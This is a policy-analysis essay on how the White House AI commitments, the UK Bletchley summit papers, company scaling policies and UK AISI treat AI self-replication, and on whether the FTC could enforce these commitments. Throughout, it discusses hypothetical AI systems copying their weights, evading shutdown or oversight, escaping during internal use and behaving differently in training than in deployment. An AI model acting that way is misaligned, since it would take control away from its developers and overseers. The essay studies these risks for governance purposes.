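Whether the White House scope rule covers a smaller model depends on the baseline. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, explaining that it "is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). This explanation follows the logic of the moving baseline, although it was not about the White House rule. A company might add that a cheap model is not a "major" release, but a cheap model may well have the most users. Small size can both hinder and help self-replication. A smaller model is usually less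 able to carry out a long series of steps, but its weights are easier to move and it needs fewer chips, so each copy is cheaper to run.

The most troubling omission is the open-weight model. A developer that publishes a model's weights removes the hardest step in self-replication, and it cannot recall them if someone later discovers a problem. Testing the model as released would not be enough, because other people can train it further. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the treatment of released weights "a gaping hole" in the commitments, and noted that an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 had appeared online within a day of the model's release. The security commitment protects only unreleased weights, and Ee and O'Brien found no guidance on how a company should decide whether to publish them.

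A weaker model that anyone can download could pose a greater replication risk than a stronger one that runs on servers its developer can switch off. The weaker model's developer can fairly respond that it is less likely to manage the whole task and that stronger models are already on sale.

The clause does not cover the internal model, for a different reason. The companies promised a regime for "public releases", so the model's power is irrelevant. The heading of the first commitment refers to red-teaming "models or systems" without mentioning release, but the more specific sentence below it is the better guide to what the companies agreed to do. The security commitment does apply to unreleased weights for models in scope. The developer must guard this model's weights against its own employees, but it has no duty to check whether the model could copy them itself. If the developer later sells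 the model, the clause may apply, but its staff may already have used the model for months, which is the kind of use that worried Barnes.

### What the companies must publish

The sixth commitment is the main way for outsiders to learn about the tests. The companies agreed to publish a report for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports "should include" the safety evaluations the company conducted, among them tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". WilmerHale observed that the companies did not settle how often they would report or in how much detail.

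The exception for irresponsible disclosure makes good sense for weapons, because a full account of a test could teach someone how to make one. It is less persuasive for self-replication. A company can safely publish that its model failed to set up a copy of itself. If the model succeeded, the details might help a criminal build a self-copying agent, but the company could still publish the result and leave out the method. The companies did not promise to do so. Each decides for itself what is responsible to disclose, and it could most easily justify withholding a successful test, which is the result the public would most want to know.

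The reports also cover only evaluations that the company "conducted". A company that ran no test for self-replication has no result to include, and it did not promise to list the tests it skipped. If a report doesn't mention self-replication, the company may not have tested for it, or it may have tested and kept the result private.

The companies also agreed that the reports should include the results of adversarial testing of a model's fitness for deployment, and the exception for irresponsible disclosure is not attached to those words. A company that tested for self-replication during red-teaming would therefore seem to have to publish the result, unless it classified the test as a dangerous capability evaluation, which the exception does cover. It could easily do so.

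The stronger passage is at the end of the first commitment, where companies committed to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures" in the reports promised in the sixth. Wang and colleagues treat the sixth as the only commitment to make information public, but the first also does so, with no exception for procedures. A company can withhold the details of a dangerous result and still tell the public whether its red-teaming covers self-replication, who does the testing and what tools they give the model.

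## What the UK risk papers say

The White House asked companies to pay attention to self-replication but did not explain why or indicate whether any model was close to being able to do it. The British papers of 25 October 2023 briefly cover both points. The discussion paper and Annexes A and B together contain three sentences and one list item about AI systems copying themselves.

The UK government's discussion paper also mentions malware, biases that models replicate from their training data, and computer worms in its glossary, but none of these passages is about AI systems copying themselves.

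### Two passages in the discussion paper

The first passage is in the discussion paper's section on misuse, under cyberattacks. The UK government wrote that future AI systems might carry out their own attacks over the internet, and that autonomous replication and "self-improving exploit generation" were "of particular concern". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, so the second phrase presumably refers to a system that gets better at writing such code with practice.

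The government did not explain why it chose these two. It probably chose them because they would remove two ordinary limits on an attack: how many machines the attacker controls and how many software flaws the attacker knows about.

Misuse is a slightly odd heading for this passage, since misuse normally involves a person with bad intentions and the passage is about systems acting by themselves. But a criminal could launch an agent and then lose control of it. The placement lends limited support to Meta's later claim that its tests of autonomous cyber capabilities were relevant to self-replication, because in the second passage the government listed cyber offence and replication as separate capabilities.

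That second passage comes under loss of control. The government named manipulation, cyber offence, and autonomous replication and adaptation as three kinds of capability that could help an AI system reduce human control. It wrote that models had shown early signs of abilities that might lead to them. It also wrote that controlling AI systems could become "much harder" if they could persist, replicate and adapt in cyberspace, but added, "No current AI systems have this capability". Researchers had found only that AI agents could perform some of the relevant tasks.

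The paper gives less support for its claims about replication than for those about manipulation and cyber offence. It gives four examples of manipulation, including an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated model and often adopted its opinion. It covers cyber offence in a separate, earlier section. It gives no example of replication and does not explain why copying would make control so much harder.

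### The single source

Each of the two passages has one footnote, and both footnotes cite the same paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which ARC Evals published in August 2023 after testing four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The UK government credited the paper to "ARC Evals" in one note and to "Kinniment et al." in the other, so a reader who checked only the names would count two sources.

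Elsewhere in its notes, the government cited the GPT-4 system card and the paper on extreme risks by Shevlane and colleagues. Both discuss replication, but the government cited them on other subjects. Even if it had cited them on replication, its experimental evidence would still have come from one team, because Shevlane and colleagues described the danger without testing for it, and ARC also ran the test in the system card.

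Results from a few agents are weak evidence for a claim about all current AI systems. The government warned in the same paper that models could be more capable than tests indicate, because better prompts, tools and scaffolds, or cheap extra training, can bring out abilities that testers missed. The evidence supported only the claim that nobody had shown a system with this capability. The stronger claim, that no current system had it, was probably also true, because the agents of 2023 often got stuck on much simpler tasks.

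The discussion paper's claim describes the models of October 2023, although the web version is marked "Updated 28 April 2025". The only update listed on the UK government's publication page is the addition of Annex C. For later models, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a better source, as it draws on two years of testing that began in November 2023.

### Disposition and capability

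The UK government wrote in its discussion paper that, to actively reduce human control, an AI system must have both the disposition to do so and the capabilities to succeed "in the face of countermeasures".

The disposition could come from a person, such as a terrorist who instructs a system to cause harm or someone who gives it the objective of preserving itself. It could also come from a goal that nobody intended. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want from a model, so they train it to score well on an approximate measure, and it may learn to pursue something else. Many goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, as OpenAI had argued in explaining power-seeking.

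The government concluded that a disposition to reduce human control would be a risk only in a system capable of acting on it. Replication is one such capability, so a reliable finding that a model cannot replicate is reassuring about this danger, whatever the model's goals are. A finding that it can replicate is harder to interpret because it does not show whether the model would ever try.

The White House had good reason to ask about the "capacity" of models to self-replicate. A company that sells access to a model cannot know what every customer will tell it to do, and a single instruction from a malicious customer can make a model try to copy itself even if it has no disposition to do so otherwise.

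The wording on countermeasures sets a higher bar than Barnes's threshold, which assumed that no human would resist. Even a system that overcame countermeasures would not necessarily be able to cause a catastrophe. The government wrote that AI systems would also need some control over things such as military or financial systems. Replication would help a system stay out of reach, but it would need other abilities to gain that control.

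### Annex A and the off switch

In Annex A, the Government Office for Science discussed existential risk, meaning human extinction or the collapse of society, and described three ways AI might cause either. People might come to depend on AI systems they did not understand. One company's model might end up controlling many important systems and then fail. Or a capable system might pursue a goal in a way that harmed people, which the office noted would require the system to avoid being corrected or switched off.

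Self-replication matters mainly to an AI system's ability to evade shutdown or human oversight. It matters less when people depend on the system. If a country's hospitals could not function without it, people would be unable to switch it off even if there were only one copy. In paragraph 90, officials listed self-replication as part of the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, together with a system's ability to move its own code between digital locations. The other capabilities on the list were autonomy, cooperation with other advanced AI systems, self-improvement, and "situational awareness", which might lead a model to behave differently in training than in use.

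Copying is an unusual way to evade shutdown because the original model does not have to resist. Officials wrote that experts disagreed about whether developers could build reliable shutdown systems into future models. A developer that built one for models on its own servers would still have to prevent copying or make sure the system worked in every copy.

Officials gave no source for the list except to say that the capabilities had been "highlighted to us". The Government Office for Science had consulted experts between April and September 2023, and more than 50 contributed. They included Demis Hassabis and six others from Google DeepMind, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and many academics with no stated link to an AI company. Annex A does not identify who raised self-replication. Its references include the GPT-4 system card, but officials cited it in a passage about exam results.

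The papers did not develop the idea of self-replication either. Annex A contains five scenarios for 2030, and no AI system copies itself in any of them. In the closest one, agents built from open-source tools hijack other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks.

Experts disagree about whether abilities such as self-replication could emerge unplanned, and Annex A explains why this matters for regulation. A government can forbid companies to build a self-copying system, but the ban is much less useful if the ability emerges in a model built for something else. The developer may not know that it has broken the rule unless it tests for the ability.

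Officials reported some agreement among experts on which characteristics were riskiest, but no consensus on when they might appear. They wrote that "universally agreed metrics" to test for these characteristics did not yet exist. ARC Evals had published tests about two months earlier, but companies had no shared standard for comparing their results.

Annex A also lists possible precautions, including tripwires that would shut down a misbehaving system, limits on the tools a model can use, and a requirement to report the training of very large models. Officials said it was uncertain whether the technical measures would work, and they did not recommend any of the precautions as policy.

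### The silence of Annex B

Annex B does not mention AI systems copying themselves and has no section on loss of control. It defines a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent", and the actors it names are people who might use AI as a tool, such as criminals, terrorists and political activists.

Annex B's closest statement to self-replication was its judgement that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". An agent that had to break into other people's machines to run its copies would need much of that ability. Annex B includes the probability scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance, so officials did not regard fully automated hacking as remote.

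According to the UK government's press release, Annex B drew on intelligence assessments. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), called it an "unusual decision" to publish a paper that included previously classified information, but he did not specify which information. There is no sign that secret evidence lay behind the warnings about replication. The discussion paper's footnotes cite a public research paper, Annex A relied on consulted experts, and the annex that used intelligence assessments does not mention replication.

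### The doubters

The discussion paper recorded disagreement at almost every step of the argument. Some experts doubted that anyone would ever build highly capable general-purpose agents, and some thought that such agents would be easy to control. Many considered loss of control very unlikely, and some argued that focusing on it distracted from present harms. On the other side, the paper cited the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

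The government's own summary was that catastrophic loss of control "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". This refers to a catastrophe in which AI systems have power over something like an army or a financial system, so quoting it as a verdict on self-replication would be a mistake. Someone could expect models to learn to copy themselves within a few years and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

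Annex A was, if anything, more sceptical. It said that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, but that many experts considered one "highly unlikely". On the intelligence analysts' scale included in Annex A, those words would mean 10 to 20%, but the experts probably didn't mean that, since the main text describes the likelihood as very low. The UK government also pointed out that many of the experts who claimed that human-level AI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and that companies benefit when investors believe their models are powerful.

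Both papers cite the same essay by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna in *Scientific American* for the argument about distraction. The footnotes therefore offer few sources for the doubters' case, as for the claims about replication. Annex A still accepts part of that case, stating that it would be "inefficient" to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones.

The papers also report a concern that nobody can independently test hypothetical future capabilities. This is a strong objection to confident predictions of extinction, which no experiment can check, but a weaker one to work on self-replication, because testers can give today's models the individual steps of self-replication and see which ones they complete.

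Early readers noticed the caveats. A forum post from the week before the summit, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, remarked that mentions of catastrophic risk often came with a warning that it was "controversial". It quoted passages on competition between companies and on loss of control, but neither of the passages on replication.

### Disclaimers and reviewers

The UK government stated that the discussion paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) and put "Not a statement of government policy" at the top of Annex A. Annex B has no such line of its own. The papers are good evidence of what officials told the summit's participants about replication, but they don't commit ministers to anything. The government also explained in the discussion paper's introduction that it had concentrated on the evidence for risks, so the paper is not a neutral survey.

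Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper. One was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Its testing team wrote the only paper that the government cited on replication. Christiano may have suggested that the discussion paper cover replication, but these connections don't prove it.

The review alone does not show this. According to the acknowledgements, the panel "only provided comments for consideration", and the paper does not represent its members' views. The government did not include the comments on its publication page, so outsiders cannot tell whether the replication passages were already in the draft Christiano received. He was also one of eight reviewers, including Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The review does show that someone who knew ARC's work first-hand had a chance to correct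 the government's description of it.

Besides the review, ARC had closer links to the government. On 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a government research team that later became the AI Safety Institute, announced that Christiano had joined its advisory board. The same progress report named ARC Evals as a partner in assessing risks before the summit, and described ARC Evals' earlier work as evaluating "autonomous replication and adaptation". Seven weeks later, the same phrase appeared as an item in the discussion paper. The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose email address is on the paper's publication page. The term therefore probably came from ARC Evals through the Taskforce, whether or not Christiano commented on it.

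In Annex A, officials listed self-replication among the most worrying capabilities, although Christiano is not a named contributor and the ARC Evals paper is not in the references. This is a reason not to attribute all concern about self-replication to ARC. Other experts were also raising it by the summer of 2023.

### Next to the American text

The table compares what each document offers a reader who wants to know about self-replication.

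| Text | How it treats self-replication | Danger it connects with it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | A subject for companies' red-teaming | None stated | None |
| Discussion paper, on cyberattacks | A behaviour "of particular concern" | AI systems that attack by themselves | ARC Evals paper |
| Discussion paper, on loss of control | A capability that no system yet had | AI systems becoming much harder to control | ARC Evals paper |
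| Annex A | Part of the ability to evade shutdown | Existential risk | Unnamed experts |
| Annex B | Not mentioned | None | None |

In these papers, the British government gave reasons for concern about self-replication, which the White House had not done when it told companies to consider it in their tests. The papers did not ask companies to do anything, however. The two approaches would have worked better together, because the American clause gives testers no example of what to look for. The discussion paper's phrase "persist, replicate, and adapt" suggests a test in which the copy has to keep running and cope when someone blocks it.

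The British officials do not appear to have been responding to the American clause. The discussion paper does not mention the White House commitments. Annex A mentions them twice, once as an example of international activity and once for their promises on outside experts and information sharing, but it cites the White House fact sheet, which omits self-replication. The two governments more probably took up the subject from the same circle of company staff and outside testers.

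By February 2024, Hogarth had included the ability to "autonomously replicate" among the capabilities that the AI Safety Institute would evaluate. A British government body had therefore taken on some of the testing that the White House left to companies.

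## What the Bletchley summit asked of companies and governments

The requests to companies and governments appeared in documents from the weeks around the summit: a list of safety practices for AI companies, the summit's statements, and the paper that set out the work of the UK AI Safety Institute. The British risk papers contained no requests. The British government named self-replication in the list and in the institute's paper, but the summit's statements do not mention it.

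### A menu with one mention of replication

In *Emerging processes*, the UK government listed 42 practices under nine headings. Six cover subjects that many leading companies had already made promises about in July, such as red-teaming and the security of model weights. The most important addition is "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

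A company first sets risk thresholds, the findings that would trigger action. Each should be specific enough that people with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed it. The company then commits to particular safeguards for each threshold, and prepares to pause training or restrict access if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Because tests can miss things, the government suggested adding a lower "buffer" threshold as an early warning. A company whose model crosses a threshold should tell the government, and do so again before release, once the safeguards are in place.

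The White House clause sets no pass mark and no consequence for failing, and this procedure would add both. For self-replication, a company might set its threshold at a model that can obtain its own weights and start a working copy on a rented server. The buffer could be a model that can do all of this except obtain the weights. But the government's own examples of thresholds concern cyberattacks and fraud, and the chapter on scaling does not mention replication.

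The UK government's paper for the summit, "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety", mentions self-replication once. Its chapter on evaluation advises companies to test for "controllability issues", which "could include" autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Because ARA is only an example, a company could follow this advice by testing for a different controllability issue.

The advice on testing is better. Before training a new frontier model, a company should examine earlier ones to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. It should test the new model during training, before release and at regular intervals afterwards. Outside testers should get enough time, the means to fine-tune the model, and a version without safety mitigations. The government thanked ARC for contributing to the document, which may be why the advice addresses the limits of ARC's GPT-4 test so well.

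The White House clause covers only public releases, but the UK government also addressed models that a company uses only internally. It counted internal use as a stage of deployment that might need its own safeguards, and it wanted companies to report serious incidents and near misses even when the system had not been released. These would plausibly include a model nearly escaping from a laboratory.

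The practices in the document were voluntary, though much of it is in the imperative ("Evaluate models for...") and a quoted line can sound like an order. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, had asked leading companies for their safety policies in September, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). The seven that answered were the first seven signatories of the White House commitments, with Google DeepMind answering for Google. Their policies came out on 27 October, the same day as the government's list of practices. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal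 AI safety policy enquiries* shows that the company had sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, so it was responding to the nine headings three weeks before the government published the practices under them.

Anthropic provided the most detail on self-replication. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter precautions than the one below. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "autonomous replication in the lab".

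Anthropic defined the replication trigger as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks it developed in consultation with Paul Christiano and ARC Evals. The tasks cover the basic abilities a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world. A model also counts as ASL-3 if it could reach 50% after further improvement, such as fine-tuning or a better scaffold, for less than 1% of its training cost. This addresses the main weakness of ARC's test of GPT-4, which didn't include fine-tuning.

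Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training an ASL-3 model, so that criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights and even a state could do so only at significant expense. If the security was not ready, the company would pause. These measures are mostly aimed at human thieves, but Anthropic also listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks the measures should contain.

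The 50% figure is inexact because it is an aggregate success rate, which a model could reach by doing well on the easier tasks alone. The tasks also assume that nobody tries to stop the model, which Anthropic said "limits the risk significantly". Barnes had described the same low bar in June.

In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with the government's guidance on scaling. One of its main recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that can be verified. The replication trigger comes closer to this than the misuse trigger, which depends on what counts as a substantial increase in risk. But the replication trigger is a percentage, which can be verified only if someone outside the company can see the tests and the results. IAPS therefore wanted outside scrutiny of the tests and results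 by the time a model reached ASL-3.

Anthropic told the British government in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that ARC had evaluated its systems for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could gather resources, "make copies of itself, and become hard to shut down". It gave no results there. It also said it had supported including red-teaming in the July commitments. This makes it slightly more likely that Anthropic was a source of the White House clause, though it could have supported red-teaming in general without proposing that item.

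OpenAI's summit policy has a separate passage on self-replication. OpenAI (2023) reported that outsiders had tested GPT-4 before release for four frontier risks: weapons, cyber risk, tool use and self-replication. These are the first four subjects on the White House list, in the same order. But ARC had run the replication test before March, and GPT-4 was already on sale when OpenAI signed the commitments. The test shows that OpenAI had once done the testing described in the clause, but not that it kept the commitment after signing.

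OpenAI described ARC's test of GPT-4 a little more confidently than it had in the system card. It wrote that ARC had found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replication and had "therefore concluded" that the model was unlikely to be capable of it. It left out the limits of the test, which it had admitted in the system card.

OpenAI's first major release after signing the July commitments was DALL-E 3, an image generator. The company said it had tested the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but reported no test for self-replication. That was sensible for an image generator, whatever the commitments literally required.

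Two of OpenAI's plans went beyond testing. One was a working group in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to let AI companies confidentially warn each other about dangerous capabilities such as self-replication. This would carry out part of the second White House commitment, though OpenAI did not mention sharing the warnings with governments. The other was a Preparedness Framework for tracking several frontier risks, including autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which OpenAI was still developing and for which it had not yet set a threshold.

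Less information is available on Amazon, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. Outside reviewers scored four of these five companies. None of the four had published a scaling policy by then, so none could cite a replication threshold in one. Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy instead.

### The Cambridge scores

Within days of the companies' answers, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six of the seven policies, all but Inflection's, against the government's 42 practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published their rapid review. A group of 15 researchers gave a policy two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score. The grades below follow the reviewers' scale, on which anything under 50% is an F.

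| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of weights and monitoring of misuse |

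These scores barely reflect how companies handled self-replication. The government mentioned it only as one example within one practice, so a company that ignored it could still have scored 82 out of 84, or almost 98%. Anthropic, the only company with a published replication threshold, lost points for how it handled training data.

The reviewers described the list as best practice that companies "should be following", whereas the government had offered it as a set of options from which companies could choose. The reviewers also scored what companies had written, which may not match what the companies did.

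None of the six companies met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, including by rapidly withdrawing a model. This result bears on replication because a company that cannot quickly withdraw a model from its own servers is poorly placed to deal with copies elsewhere.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that none of the policies came close to being adequate. He wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, so no company developing such systems could have met his standard. Soares and Gray's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023) also contains a more practical objection. Soares could find no plan for what happens if a test comes back positive and the leading companies agree that they cannot safely continue, but smaller groups are not far behind. A replication threshold has this weakness because it binds only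 the company that set it.

Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, doubted that written answers offered much to assess unless a company disputed the question or said something foolish. He recommended also looking at companies' track records. Both men ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, whereas the Cambridge reviewers scored OpenAI a point below Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

### Control in the summit's own texts

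The Bletchley Declaration does not mention self-replication. In a passage that the House of Lords Library quotes, it warns of substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A model that copies itself could be a case of misuse, if a criminal tells it to, or an issue of control, if it does so against everyone's wishes. The countries agreed that it was especially urgent to understand such risks and how to address them, but they did not say which abilities anyone should test for.

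The first day's roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, went into more detail. The summary in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes the AI systems of the time as "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed when they had to plan over time towards a goal, and had little ability to act in the real world.

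The summary does not mention copying, but the same three weaknesses would have stopped a model from replicating, since an agent would have to keep working without new instructions, complete a long series of steps, and rent or break into a server. The roundtable's view therefore agrees with the discussion paper's statement that no current system could replicate itself. But developers were trying hard to remove all three weaknesses, and the summary predicted that future models would probably improve on each of them. The phrase "relatively easily controlled" therefore describes only the models of that time.

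The summary states that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems able to substantially evade human control. It suggests that stronger action "may be suitable" in the near term, possibly including a pause in some aspects of frontier development. A pause would be far more drastic than testing for replication, but the summary sets no date for the suggestion and addresses it to nobody in particular. The British government published the summaries as chair of the summit and "not as a UK government policy document".

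Other roundtables touched on who should be responsible. Donelan chaired the one on company policies. According to its summary, these policies are "just the baseline" and do not replace government standards and regulation, and better ones were needed within months. At the scientists' roundtable, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, there was a call for "non-removable off switches", which would also have to work in any copy of a model.

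### Who agreed to testing

On 2 November, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to a statement on testing new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore. China, which had agreed to the Declaration, is not listed. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Of these, Mistral and xAI had not signed the White House commitments.

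The participants accepted the need to test frontier models for harmful capabilities before and after deployment. Developers were responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests, and governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders also tested models. The summit statement lists national security, public safety and societal harm as the areas for testing to cover, but does not mention replication or loss of control.

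The summit's testing arrangement contained few firm commitments. The companies did not promise to hand over any model for testing, or to wait for the results before releasing one. The governments said they "plan" to invest in testing, depending on their circumstances, and to share results when it is safe to do so.

The statement gives each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries", but most of the leading developers were American. Although Britain remained responsible for protecting its citizens from models deployed there, the statement gave it no right to examine an American model before release. Its new institute would therefore depend on the companies' cooperation.

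### The task passes to a public body

The UK government presented *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper of UK AISI, to Parliament in November 2023. The paper mentions replication twice. The main text lists "autonomously replicating" among the abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control. A box on early priorities says that the institute's tests will try to measure relevant abilities, such as the ability to "autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene".

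This description is more useful than the one in *Emerging processes*. It addresses what a model can do and what it tends to do separately. It also includes how the model responds when people try to stop it, which ARC's test on GPT-4 left out. The institute's remit covers open models too, whereas under the White House clause, a weaker model with published weights could go untested.

In her foreword, Donelan quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Six months earlier, a former Biden official had dismissed super-powerful AI as a science fiction trope. Donelan conceded that people disputed whether some risks existed, and she wanted a public body to look for evidence.

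The paper gives a good reason not to leave testing to the companies. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the firms that built them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. A company that reports that its model failed to replicate itself may be right, but it has a commercial interest in reporting that result.

The institute took on the testing but had no power over what happened afterwards. It "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The government hoped that better information would lead companies and ministers to make better decisions. A positive result would therefore have no automatic effect, as under the White House clause, but someone other than the developer would know about it. Companies remained responsible for their own testing, and the government did not suggest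 that the institute's work would replace it.

The remit was cautiously worded (early tests would "likely" cover loss of control), but the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, later built RepliBench. It tests for self-replication and other abilities because a model would need them to evade control.

### Seoul, and the missing British law

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they were to set their own thresholds for severe risks. Anthropic had started doing this in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies with such policies. Of the seven companies that had answered the British government in 2023, only Inflection is absent from the list.

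This closed the biggest gap that the Cambridge reviewers had found. But a company that chooses its own thresholds can also choose not to have one for replication. In October 2023, OpenAI said it intended to track autonomous replication and adaptation. The tracked categories in its revised *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a separate group of research categories, for risks that are poorly understood or hard to test. There may be sound scientific reasons for the move, but OpenAI made it on its own authority.

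The Seoul promises are no more binding than the earlier ones. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described what the company had agreed to at both Bletchley and Seoul as "voluntary commitments".

In January 2026, the House of Lords Library found that the UK still had no AI-specific legislation and that the government had published no bill. Labour had promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the government repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech. In January 2025, the government also said it intended to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. But in December 2025, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs that she was thinking about action in specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

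The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the law to require testing of AI systems before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed making cloud companies liable for AI systems that escape human control and run on their hardware. That proposal would deal with replication more directly than anything in the Bletchley documents, because a cloud company can shut down a copy that the developer cannot reach.

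In the meantime, the institute tests only the models that companies give it access to. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The two had worked together on earlier models, and according to the Financial Times, the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

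## Which legal duties followed

The 2023 promises did not lead to any US federal law requiring companies to test whether their models can copy themselves. Executive Order 14110 came closest by requiring developers of very large models to report the results of any such tests they had run, but it lasted less than fifteen months. The promises may still have some legal force, because US consumer protection law can apply to a company that deceives the public about what it does.

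### Commitments without an enforcer

Most early readers thought nobody could enforce the commitments. A law-firm note on JD Supra called them "non-binding duties" that no government action enforces. The privacy group EPIC pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement gave no method for holding companies accountable. Michael Depp of CNAS complained that the administration's work on AI risk had so far produced mostly nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks.

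In its preamble, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", which suggests that officials did not think the companies were already bound.

The White House commitments do not look like a contract. Under American law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and the government gave the companies little except publicity. Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without such an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but it is hard to think of a customer who lost money because a company failed to test for self-replication.

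### The deception argument

Davis Wright Tremaine agreed that the voluntary commitments had no enforcement terms, but warned clients that a company that signed and then broke them could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bars unfair or deceptive trade practices. The firm noted that the FTC had previously found that a company may violate Section 5 by breaking a public promise, and that the agency had said it would monitor what generative AI companies told the public.

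Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which the agency summarised in the Federal Register (2016), a company acts deceptively if something it says, leaves out or does would probably mislead a reasonable customer in that situation. The misleading point must also be material, which means likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

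The agency has used Section 5 to enforce a voluntary scheme before. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement with the European Union, which began in 2000, American companies could certify that they protected Europeans' personal data to an agreed standard. The FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to be taking part. However, Safe Harbor had two features that made it easier to enforce and that the White House commitments lack: its founding documents identified the FTC as an enforcer, and companies had to renew their certification every year.

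### A company that never tested

Suppose a company signed the commitments in July 2023 and put the text on its website. It later released a flagship model that was clearly within their scope without testing it for self-replication, and the FTC found out.

The FTC would need a misleading statement. Its 1983 statement lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has found deceptive, and that seems to fit. But later in the statement, the FTC refers to services promised "under a warranty or by contract", and the White House commitments are neither. The company would also argue that the clause, read literally, promised attention to self-replication and not a test. The FTC could reasonably answer that its policy is to hold a company responsible when a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false.

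A bigger difficulty is that the company made a promise about the future. If it meant to test in 2023 and dropped the plan a year later, it did not deceive anyone when it signed. The FTC's case would be much stronger if the company had left the promise on its website after dropping the plan, or had repeated it when releasing the model. The case would be stronger still if it had written in a system card that it tested for self-replication, a statement of fact the FTC could check against the company's records.

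Another question is which consumers the promise could have misled. The companies made the promise to the White House, and officials left self-replication out of the fact sheet that most people read, so few chatbot users can have known about it. But OpenAI published the full text on its own site, and a large corporate customer comparing suppliers might well have read it. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

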